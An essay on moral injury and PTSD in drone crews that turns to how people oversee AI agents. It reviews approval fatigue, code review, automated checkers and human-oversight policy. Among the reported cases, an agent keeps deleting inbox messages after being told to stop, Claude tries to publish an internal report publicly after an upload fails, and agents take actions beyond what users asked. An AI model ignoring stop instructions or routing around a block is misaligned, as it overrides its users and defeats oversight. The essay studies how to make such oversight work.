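The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea of moral injury in the 1990s while treating Vietnam veterans. He defined it as the result of a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority in a high-stakes situation. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues proposed a broader definition, which covers any act that violates a person's deep moral beliefs, even if the person only learns about it. A pilot whose commander lied to get a strike approved could be injured in Shay's sense, while a pilot who carelessly killed a child could be injured in Litz's sense even if every superior had behaved well.

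Psychiatrists originally understood post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) mainly as a response to fear. The 1994 criteria, which most surveys of drone crews used, required a person to have reacted to death or serious danger with intense fear, helplessness or horror. A diagnosis also required at least a month of reliving the event, avoiding reminders of it and being constantly on edge. The 2013 criteria dropped the requirement of fear and included people who repeatedly encounter disturbing details through their work, so watching a screen can now qualify. Moral injury involves mainly guilt, shame, anger and loss of trust. Burnout is exhaustion and cynicism caused by prolonged stress at work. It requires neither a trauma nor a moral wrong, so a sensor operator could burn out from two years of night shifts watching an empty desert.

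Researchers measure PTSD, burnout and moral injury with questionnaires. For PTSD, people usually rate 17 symptoms from 1 to 5, which gives a total between 17 and 85. Burnout questionnaires cover exhaustion, cynicism and whether people feel they achieve anything. The usual measure of moral injury is the nine-item Moral Injury Events Scale. People rate how much they agree that, for example, they saw things that were morally wrong or that leaders they once trusted betrayed them. Some items are about what happened and others are about how much it troubles the person, so someone who has seen a lot of wrongdoing and recovered from it can still get a fairly high score.

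Researchers don't agree on what these nine items measure. *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) lists three competing analyses. One divides the items into transgressions and betrayal, another also separates a person's own transgressions from other people's, and the last keeps that separation but has no category for betrayal. The paper also cites a 2020 review that found seven themes in military definitions of moral injury, including betrayal, a spiritual wound and visible effects such as guilt and withdrawal. Some researchers use the term for an event and others for the harm it causes. There is also no agreed threshold for moral injury, so no rate of it is comparable to a rate of PTSD.

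### How many crew members have symptoms

In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (2014), Wayne Chappelle, Tanya Goodman and colleagues found that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014) compares this with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment, and with 1% of drone operators according to their medical records.

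Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014) reported a much lower figure in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*. Of the 1,094 crew members in their 2012 survey, 17 (1.6%) had high levels of PTSD symptoms. The difference probably comes mostly from the threshold, because they counted only people who scored at least 50 out of 85. Someone can meet the 1994 symptom criteria with a score of 29, by rating six symptoms as moderate and the other 11 as absent. Neither figure is a rate of diagnosis, which requires a clinician.

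| Group | What counted as a case | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 670 US Air Force crew, 2010 | Score of 50 or more | 5% |
| 1,094 US Air Force crew, 2012 | Score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| 1,084 US Air Force crew, published 2014 | Symptoms meeting the 1994 criteria | 4.3% |
| 715 US Air Force crew exposed to a traumatic event in real time, published 2019 | Symptoms meeting the 2013 criteria | 6.2% |
| British drone operators | Probable PTSD on a questionnaire | 0% |
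| 2,856 enlisted US Army operators, 2012–2014 | Diagnosis by a clinician | 3.3% |

The British result shows that a PTSD rate can be misleading by itself. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* reports no probable cases of PTSD, but 30% of the operators had milder symptoms that were likely to impair their work, 70% said psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning, and 41% reported potentially hazardous drinking. Most of this may have had little to do with killing, since they most often mentioned the timing of the work and shift patterns as stressors. Similarly, about 11% of the crew in the American survey of 2012 reported high distress, but none of them listed combat among their main sources of stress, which were staffing and hours.

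*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) compared the records of enlisted drone operators with those of about 676,000 other enlisted soldiers. Clinicians had diagnosed PTSD in 3.3% of the operators and 6.9% of the others. After adjustment for differences such as age and recent combat deployments, operators were still 34% less likely to be diagnosed over a given period. Nelson and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure may have dulled the operators' reactions, that the job may attract or select resilient people, or that operators may hide symptoms to keep working.

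The operators were also 35% less likely to be screened for PTSD, and those who were screened had scores similar to other soldiers' after adjustment. This is consistent with many cases going unnoticed, but the evidence is weak because only 178 operators took the test. Drone crews do have reasons not to report symptoms. Tanner Yackley, a former Reaper sensor operator, explains in the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare* that he could not fly while taking a common type of antidepressant.

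Whether drone crews are doing well also depends on the comparison. In the 2010 survey, 5% of drone crew members had high PTSD symptoms, compared with 2% of airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base. According to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), the review by Norrholm and colleagues found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews of crewed aircraft. Soldiers on the ground have higher rates of PTSD, but they also come under fire. A drone crew could therefore care just as much about killing as an infantry unit and still have less PTSD.

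### What is linked to moral injury

In August 2026, Colon Rivera and colleagues, who work on aviation psychology for the US Air Force, presented the most direct study of moral injury in drone crews. About 380 people reported how often their work had exposed them to each of 16 kinds of combat event, and how much support they had from colleagues and leaders. They also filled in the Moral Injury Events Scale.

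In the 2026 study, exposure was linked to moral injury about twice as strongly as support was. Support from leaders was linked mainly to feeling less betrayed. Among exposures, the strongest links were with events that involved non-combatants or gave people a sense of responsibility, especially on the items about witnessing wrongs. An earlier survey, *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019), also found that the number of events in which bystanders were killed helped to predict who met the criteria for PTSD.

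These links don't establish causes. Feeling betrayed may lead people to rate their leaders as less supportive, and those who suffered most may have left before the survey. The exposure and moral injury questionnaires both cover what people have witnessed, so some of the link between them may come from counting the same events twice. Colon Rivera and colleagues also tested whether support weakened the effect of exposure. Across 128 analyses, they found significant results two to three times as often as expected by chance, but support was not consistently protective. The comparison with chance is hard to interpret because the analyses used the same few hundred people and overlapping scores.

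Better evidence may come from a study that Congress ordered in the 2026 defence authorisation act. The Pentagon has to report by December 2026 on PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury among drone crews, and no results appeared to be public at the start of the month. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the study also covers people who analyse combat images or assess targets. It will compare drone personnel with the crews of crewed aircraft and with people in non-flying combat roles, which should make the rates easier to interpret. But the version proposed in Representative Horsford's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) contains nothing about the quality of decisions, so a study on those lines could show which personnel were harmed without showing whether they had exercised good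 judgment.

A drone researcher told DefenseScoop that the study was unlikely to cover the short-range drone fighting seen in Ukraine, because American forces have little experience of it. Results from Nevada may not apply to Ukrainian operators, many of whom work within range of Russian drones and artillery. Their distress will often include fear for their own lives, which makes it harder to use as evidence of moral concern.

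### What distress proves

Guilt over a death shows that a person has registered that it mattered, which is part of grasping the stakes. Campo's crews reacted worst after hurting or nearly hurting the wrong people, which fits this reading. But a person may recognize the stakes only after the strike. A pilot who first learns from the aftermath that there was a child in the house can be devastated without having weighed the child's life before firing.

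People can also suffer over events in which they made no decision. One of the strongest reactions Campo recorded came from a man whose aircraft had circled overhead while friendly troops died. He broke down describing it two years later. Yackley said that the aftermath of a missile strike was difficult, but that what he had watched people do to each other stayed with him most. Both men made a moral judgment in the everyday sense, because they recognised that something terrible was happening, but their distress is not evidence of how either would decide whether to approve a strike.

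Campo found that sensor operators ranked above pilots in 14 of his 15 categories of negative reaction to a first kill, although few of the differences were statistically significant. If distress came mainly from judging, pilots should suffer more, because they decide whether to fire. Campo had reason to expect that pilots would, since British doctors in the Second World War blamed pilots' higher rate of breakdown on their greater responsibility. Sensor operators were also about three years younger on average, and they guide the missile.

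Responsibility probably still matters. Campo points out that crews could watch a large archive of strike videos, apparently without widespread harm, and concludes that seeing a death on a screen is different from being responsible for it. But a person can feel responsible without having had a real choice. Campbell (2026), in *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield*, quotes the military ethicist Jesse Kirkpatrick, who thinks moral injury could arise from "too little agency or from nominal responsibility without genuine control". He adds that whether AI increases moral injury remains an open question. If he is right about the cause, a high rate of injury among approvers could mean that their approval is a formality.

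A calculation with invented figures shows how little an injury might reveal even if judging does make it more likely. Suppose half of an organisation's approvers really judge and the other half only sign. Over several years, 12% of those who judge and 8% of those who sign develop a moral injury. Before knowing anything about a particular approver, the chance that they judge is 50%. If they are injured, it becomes:

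(0.5 × 0.12) ÷ (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.08) = 60%

If the person is not injured, the probability that they exercised judgment falls only to about 49%, because most people in both groups escape injury. Nobody knows the real injury rates. If people without control are injured more often than people with it, an injury would make it less likely that the person had exercised judgment.

### What calm proves

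An approver who feels no distress may have a clear conscience. One of Campo's interviewees had no significant reaction to killing, but he had thought beforehand about taking a life and had concluded that the targets were valid. Former fighter and bomber pilots had the mildest reactions of any group in the study, and all but one said they had felt ready for their first kill by drone. Such readiness could come from careful reflection or from habit.

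Calm can also mean that a person has stopped noticing. Nelson and colleagues consider it plausible that repeated remote experiences lose their emotional impact. The ethicist Adam Henschke counts this hardening as a kind of moral injury. By that definition, the calmest person in a squadron might be the most injured, yet they would score low on a questionnaire about guilt. An approver may also be calm because of moral buffering, if they feel the machine made the decision.

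The organisation may be able to distinguish these explanations by asking a calm approver who was affected in a recent case, what would have made the action wrong, and whose decision it was. Someone with a clear conscience should be able to answer all three. Someone who has become hardened may be vaguer about the people affected than they were a year earlier. Someone who has shifted responsibility to the software will tend to say that the system chose the target. These predictions still need testing, but they concern the person's reasons, which a symptom checklist does not cover.

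### Protecting reviewers without blinding them

An organisation that wants to spare its approvers distress could hide the aftermath, blur the faces, replace video with a summary, or divide the work so that nobody sees a whole case. These measures reduce exposure, which was more strongly linked to moral injury than support was in the 2026 study. But they may also remove the reasons to hesitate, since the pilot who waited for a man to walk away from his child could do so only because he had seen the child.

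It would be just as wrong to leave people in distress on the grounds that it seems to prove they have a conscience. Distress often brings poor sleep and trouble concentrating, which make it harder to judge the next case. If the most troubled people then leave, those who remain will be the people the work affects least.

Part of the answer is to separate information from gore. Approvers still need to see what bears on the decision and to learn who died, but for most of them a written account of the aftermath is enough. Only those who assess the damage need to study the images. DefenseScoop reports that crews and analysts blamed their mental health problems partly on repeatedly viewing violence, so squadrons should replay strike videos only when there is something to learn from them.

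This will only partly reduce distress. Sharper video did not change how Campo's crews reacted, which suggests that knowing what they had done affected them more than the visual detail did. An organisation can't keep that knowledge from crews without also hiding what is at stake.

Other kinds of support, such as shorter hours, don't reduce what an approver knows. In the 2012 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week had about four times the odds of high PTSD symptoms, but that figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 17 cases. Between 2010 and 2012, the share of crew with high distress fell from about 20% to 11%, while the Air Force gave some units psychologists with top-secret clearance and several units made their shifts more predictable. These changes may have helped, but the researchers also switched from in-person paper questionnaires to an anonymous online survey.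 The clearances are a good idea in any case, because crews can't talk honestly about a strike to someone who isn't allowed to hear about it. Crews should also be able to seek help without losing their careers, or they will avoid it.

Campo's most interesting finding about support is that interviewees whose squadrons commonly socialised after a strike were less likely to have a negative emotional reaction to their first kill (15%, compared with 36% in other squadrons). Only 24% of interviewees said their squadron did this. Everyone whose reaction disrupted their work or home life came from a squadron that didn't usually socialise after a strike, apart from one person who wasn't asked.

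The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the 15% is about four people. Squadrons that socialised may also have had better commanders, easier shifts or less disturbing missions. Even so, time together after a shift is easy to arrange and doesn't involve hiding anything from the crew.

Support from colleagues could still affect approvers' judgment. Colleagues can help someone admit that a strike was wrong, or reassure them until they stop thinking about it. Which happens probably depends on whether the group treats doubt as normal or as weakness. An organisation can check by tracking distress alongside the share of planted errors that approvers catch and how well they describe the people affected. The support is working if distress falls while the other measures hold steady, but if those fall too, it may be dulling approvers' judgment.

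People whose leaders support them tend to feel less betrayed, which may be partly because good leaders give them fewer reasons to feel that way. If so, acting on a crew's objections before a strike would protect the crew better than counselling afterwards.

When an approver reports a moral injury, the organisation should also find out what went wrong with the approval, if the person agrees and their treatment stays confidential. An approver who objected and was overruled needed more power to refuse. One who learned only later that a family was in the house needed better information, and one who remembers only the queue needed more time. The injury can't show whether the approver exercised judgment, but their account of it may show what prevented them from doing so.

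## Applying the tests to people who approve AI agents' actions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions itself. An agent told to fix a bug, pay the month's invoices or update patients' records might open files, run commands and send messages. People can approve its plan before it starts, each action just before it happens, or the finished product. Programmers usually approve finished work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them into the main program.

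One approval can cover a lot of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. If a model has a time horizon of 24 hours, someone who spends ten minutes reviewing its result on a task of that length is checking what would have taken a skilled person three working days, and the model fails at about half of such tasks. The work behind one approval is likely to grow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic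 test scores it, so even work that passes its tests may not be fit to use.

People who approve AI agents' actions depend on a screen, as drone crews do. But crews are trained and approve a few grave actions, while anyone with an account can supervise an agent, whose requests are mostly trivial. Findings about crews therefore apply to these approvers better for some of the five conditions than for others.

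### No victim on the screen

Drone crews could grasp the stakes largely because they saw people. Someone who approves an agent's command usually sees only text. A request to delete 400 rows from a database looks the same whether the rows are test data or the appointments of 400 patients. Like the crews, approvers need to know who will be affected, and they need it described in ordinary words. They probably won't react as emotionally as the crews did, because row numbers don't provoke that kind of reaction.

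Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how people without software backgrounds supervise an agent doing everyday tasks. The 113 participants followed the agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each request described the action without recommending approval. Judging from Yan's totals, participants who decided on each action individually let through about 40% of the seven, although they had only 18 requests to consider and no code to read.

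Harm from an agent's action may also appear later and somewhere else, so the approver, unlike a Reaper crew, seldom sees the aftermath. A programmer who approves a faulty security check may have changed jobs by the time a thief exploits it, and an official who approves the refusal of a benefit may never meet the claimant. Organisations can partly make up for this by tracing failures back to approvals and telling the approvers what happened.

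Some harms are visible only across many cases. One job applicant's rejection isn't evidence of discrimination, but a pattern of rejections across 1,000 applicants might be. An approver who sees one application at a time can't detect that pattern, however conscientious they are, so someone has to examine the totals.

### Complete records that are hard to read

Someone reviewing code can read every line, run the program and try unusual inputs, while a drone crew can't enter a house to find out who is inside. In principle, the reviewer can have better facts than any drone crew, but they have to know where to look.

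In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes introduced a "silent" defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart signals and clicks, because a reviewer can be active without examining what matters. In an earlier interview, one regular AI user described long exchanges in which their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this".

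In Uruzgan, a drone crew's summary weakened the analysts' report of children. People who approve an AI agent's work face a closely similar danger, because the agent often writes the code, the tests and the summary they read. If it has misunderstood the task, all three may contain the same mistake. A person, or a separate program without access to the agent's code, should write some of the tests from the original request. Those tests can catch defects that the agent's own tests miss, and people are much better at noticing a failed test than a defect that triggers no warning.

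### Hundreds of requests

The research on overload and rare errors applies well to people who supervise agents, since they can face both at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

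Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each person's session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If testers refused safe commands as often as ordinary users refuse requests (3% of the time), they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones late in a session.

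An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The comparison calls for some caution because Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with this checker. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the checker wrongly blocked, and those figures are needed to calculate sensitivity (d′). But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when protecting their own work, they would still miss more than half.

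Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many people eventually stop approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data showing that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions' experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with people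 letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used for weapons, they move from being in the loop to being on it. This may be sensible, but the figures don't show whether people interrupt the right steps.

Reviewers of finished code are under similar pressure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

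| Share of pull requests | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary, or the automated reviewers replaced it successfully. But He and colleagues point out that reversals miss some defects and security incidents, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. A reversal also requires someone to notice the problem, which becomes less likely when fewer people read the code. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but no evidence that the reviewers were exercising judgment, because good software can produce good results even when people approve its changes without scrutiny.

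Reviewers don't seem to neglect AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for AI-written changes, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The number of changes seems to matter more than whether AI wrote them, so labelling code as AI-written would do little to help a reviewer who has no time to read it.

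### A view of one's own

An agent's request for approval is already a recommendation. The approver delegated the task to avoid working through it, so they usually have no answer of their own to compare with the agent's. A crew that has watched a target for days does. In the military experiments, people deferred most when they couldn't check the facts, and an approver who can't read code is in much the same position.

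The most relevant evidence for agents that handle applications or personal records comes from a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of real people and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how many sums the person they hired had solved, or how much the borrower had paid back.

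Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent this. Participants were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They tended to favour women without AI, lost this tendency with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

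Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because participants often ignored the advice. Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Someone can reject much of a machine's advice and still pass on its bias, because a slight push in the same direction across thousands of decisions changes who gets the jobs. Feeling independent is therefore poor evidence that an approver is correcting the machine.

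Participants in the experiment compared two people instead of approving an agent's decision, and the experiment rewarded them for picking good performers, not for being fair. But real employers also reward performance, and participants said in interviews that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on the results. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, along with continuous monitoring of outcomes. The monitoring should include decisions where people overruled the AI, because overruling it can add bias as well as remove it.

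### Refusing a machine

Refusing an agent should be easier than refusing a ground commander, because the agent has no rank and soldiers under fire are seldom waiting for an answer. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they are able to say no.

The pressure to approve comes from the people around the approver. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests were the official measure of success, so a reviewer who sent work back slowed progress towards the target. An organisation that sets such a target should also set one for the depth of review, or it will reward reviewers for approving work.

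A refusal also has to stop the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. An instruction in ordinary language is only an input to the model, which may fail to follow it. A refusal is more reliable if separate software blocks the action until a person approves it.

Refusing one step may not be enough, because the agent may try another way to reach its goal. At Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automated checker stopped the attempt. A person who refuses should therefore block not just one command but the result they want to avoid, such as sharing the report outside the company.

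### Can anyone oversee an agent as it works?

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic goes further in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), arguing that some agents leave no room for meaningful oversight. The paper discusses language-model agents that combine battlefield data and help manage operations. Such an agent can decide which sensors to use and when to consult a person. It interprets conflicting reports, divides a commander's goal into smaller ones, and changes its approach based on what it remembers.

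These choices largely determine which targets reach an officer. Davidovic proposes that human judgment must at least be part of the explanation for the outcome. She compares the officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld a video that proved his alibi. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the main explanation for it is the police withholding the video. She argues that if an agent selects the evidence, the officer's approval is "window-dressing".

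She also argues that a person could not watch the agent and intervene, because it processes too much information and behaves too unpredictably for anyone to follow in real time. A second AI could monitor the agent, but that system would also have to interpret its input, and the person would then be judging the monitor's performance instead of the target.

This is a strong argument against relying on someone to watch every step. The prosecutor example also shows a remedy, because courts don't depend on the police alone for evidence. Defence lawyers can find the video, and disclosure rules can require the police to hand it over. An approver with a separate source of evidence could discover what an agent had omitted, but only if they had time to use it.

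The best reply to Davidovic is that people can judge an agent's goals, limits and a sample of its results. Suppose a company tells an agent to pay this month's invoices. A manager approves that goal, forbids payments above £5,000 or to new bank accounts, and each week traces 20 payments to the original invoices. The manager's ban would explain why the agent didn't send £40,000 to a fraudster's new account. Human judgment then meets Davidovic's standard, although nobody watched the agent work.

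Limits work best when ordinary software can enforce them without interpretation, as it can with a monetary limit. Davidovic recommends safeguards that no language model interprets. Rules such as "treat applicants fairly" and "avoid excessive civilian harm" are much harder to enforce this way.

The evidence on goals is encouraging. Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as individual requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But some may reject a plan because they prefer a different method, so the figure doesn't prove that they spot bad plans.

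The evidence on limits is less encouraging. Yan asked one group to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. This group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on each action individually. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. People who are reluctant to commit to limits will get little protection from them, so an organisation should set a few firm prohibitions itself instead of leaving them to each user.

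Random samples are good for finding common errors. If 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if one action in 10,000 is disastrous, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it, and the review would come after the harm. Irreversible actions therefore need a limit or an approval beforehand. The reply to Davidovic is more convincing for invoices than for air strikes, because a strike is irreversible and the rules that govern it need interpretation.

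### The case against relying on oversight policies

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green made a broader case against human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms and identified two flaws. People are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can cite the human overseer as a safeguard and blame that person when something goes wrong.

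Green wanted to replace this with what he called institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then have a chance to review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

Others have since made similar proposals. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) called for tests of whether human oversight works in each use, and argued against relying on it where it fails. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop creates a false sense of security and can make matters worse. For example, F/A-18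 pilots keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer is more reliable. Kahn wants armed forces to concentrate on testing, training and the conditions in which people use a system.

Human oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. They may have had information about the families that the algorithm lacked. The article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the task and on what the person knows, which is a better reason to demand evidence, as Green does, than to give up on oversight.

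A person may add little to an automated checker. In Anthropic's test, people refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted everyone all day. Replacing those approvals with a checker at least removes a safeguard that barely worked. But it isn't what Green proposed, since the company that sells the agent also built the checker and published the case for it. The checker also can't make a human moral judgment, so an organisation still has to decide where it needs one.

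### An agent that makes 200 requests a day

Suppose a housing association uses an agent to manage its tenants' rent accounts. The agent makes 200 requests a day, and a member of staff has two hours to review them, which is 36 seconds each if every request gets equal time. The association can instead sort requests by whether someone can undo the action and how much harm it could do. The numbers in each class are invented.

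| Class | Example | Requests | Review | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, low stakes | Correct a phone number | 150 | 15 at random afterwards, 1 minute each | 15 minutes |
| Reversible, high stakes | Change next month's rent | 30 | All before the bill goes out, 1 minute each | 30 minutes |
| Irreversible, low stakes | Send a routine reminder | 14 | All beforehand, 1 minute each | 14 minutes |
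| Irreversible, high stakes | Start court action over unpaid rent | 6 | All beforehand, 10 minutes each | 60 minutes |

The total is 119 minutes, but the six most serious requests now get ten minutes each. That is enough time to open the payment records, check whether the association caused the debt by mistake, and read the tenant's letters. Correcting a phone number needs only a factual check, but with these requests the approver can make a moral judgment, such as whether to take a family to court when the policy allows it but the father has just lost his job.

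At 70% utilization, 119 minutes of review takes up nearly three hours of the working day. A full-time approver has 336 minutes of review time in an eight-hour day, which is enough to review two such agents but not three.

The random sample is small, but it will catch repeated mistakes. If three of the 150 low-stakes actions are wrong each day, a daily sample of 15 has about a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and about an 80% chance over five days. A delay of a few days is tolerable for a wrong phone number but not for a wrongful court case, so the approver sees every court case before it is filed.

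A change counts as reversible only if someone is likely to notice a mistake before it hurts anyone. The association can correct a wrong rent bill on its own system, but by then a tenant may have borrowed money to pay it. The association can make more actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding letters until the next morning. It also needs limits on totals, because 1,000 refunds of £5 cost as much as one of £5,000.

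The agent should not sort its own requests. Fixed rules based on the type of action and the amount of money are safer, and doubtful requests should go into the higher class. Software can help with the sorting, but it makes mistakes. Yan tested a language model that classified tools from their descriptions. On 100 deliberately difficult examples, its labels matched people's 90% of the time for a tool's main action and 78% of the time for how sensitive the data was.

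Yan's results also suggest that sorting may not improve judgment. The participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet they approved more of the overreaching actions. Eighteen requests may have been too few to tire anyone, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve. The association can test whether its own approvers use the extra time well by planting about one unjustified court request a week among the 30 or so real ones. If the approvers still miss most of the planted requests after several months, the association should stop letting the agent propose court action and have a member of staff prepare each case from the original records.
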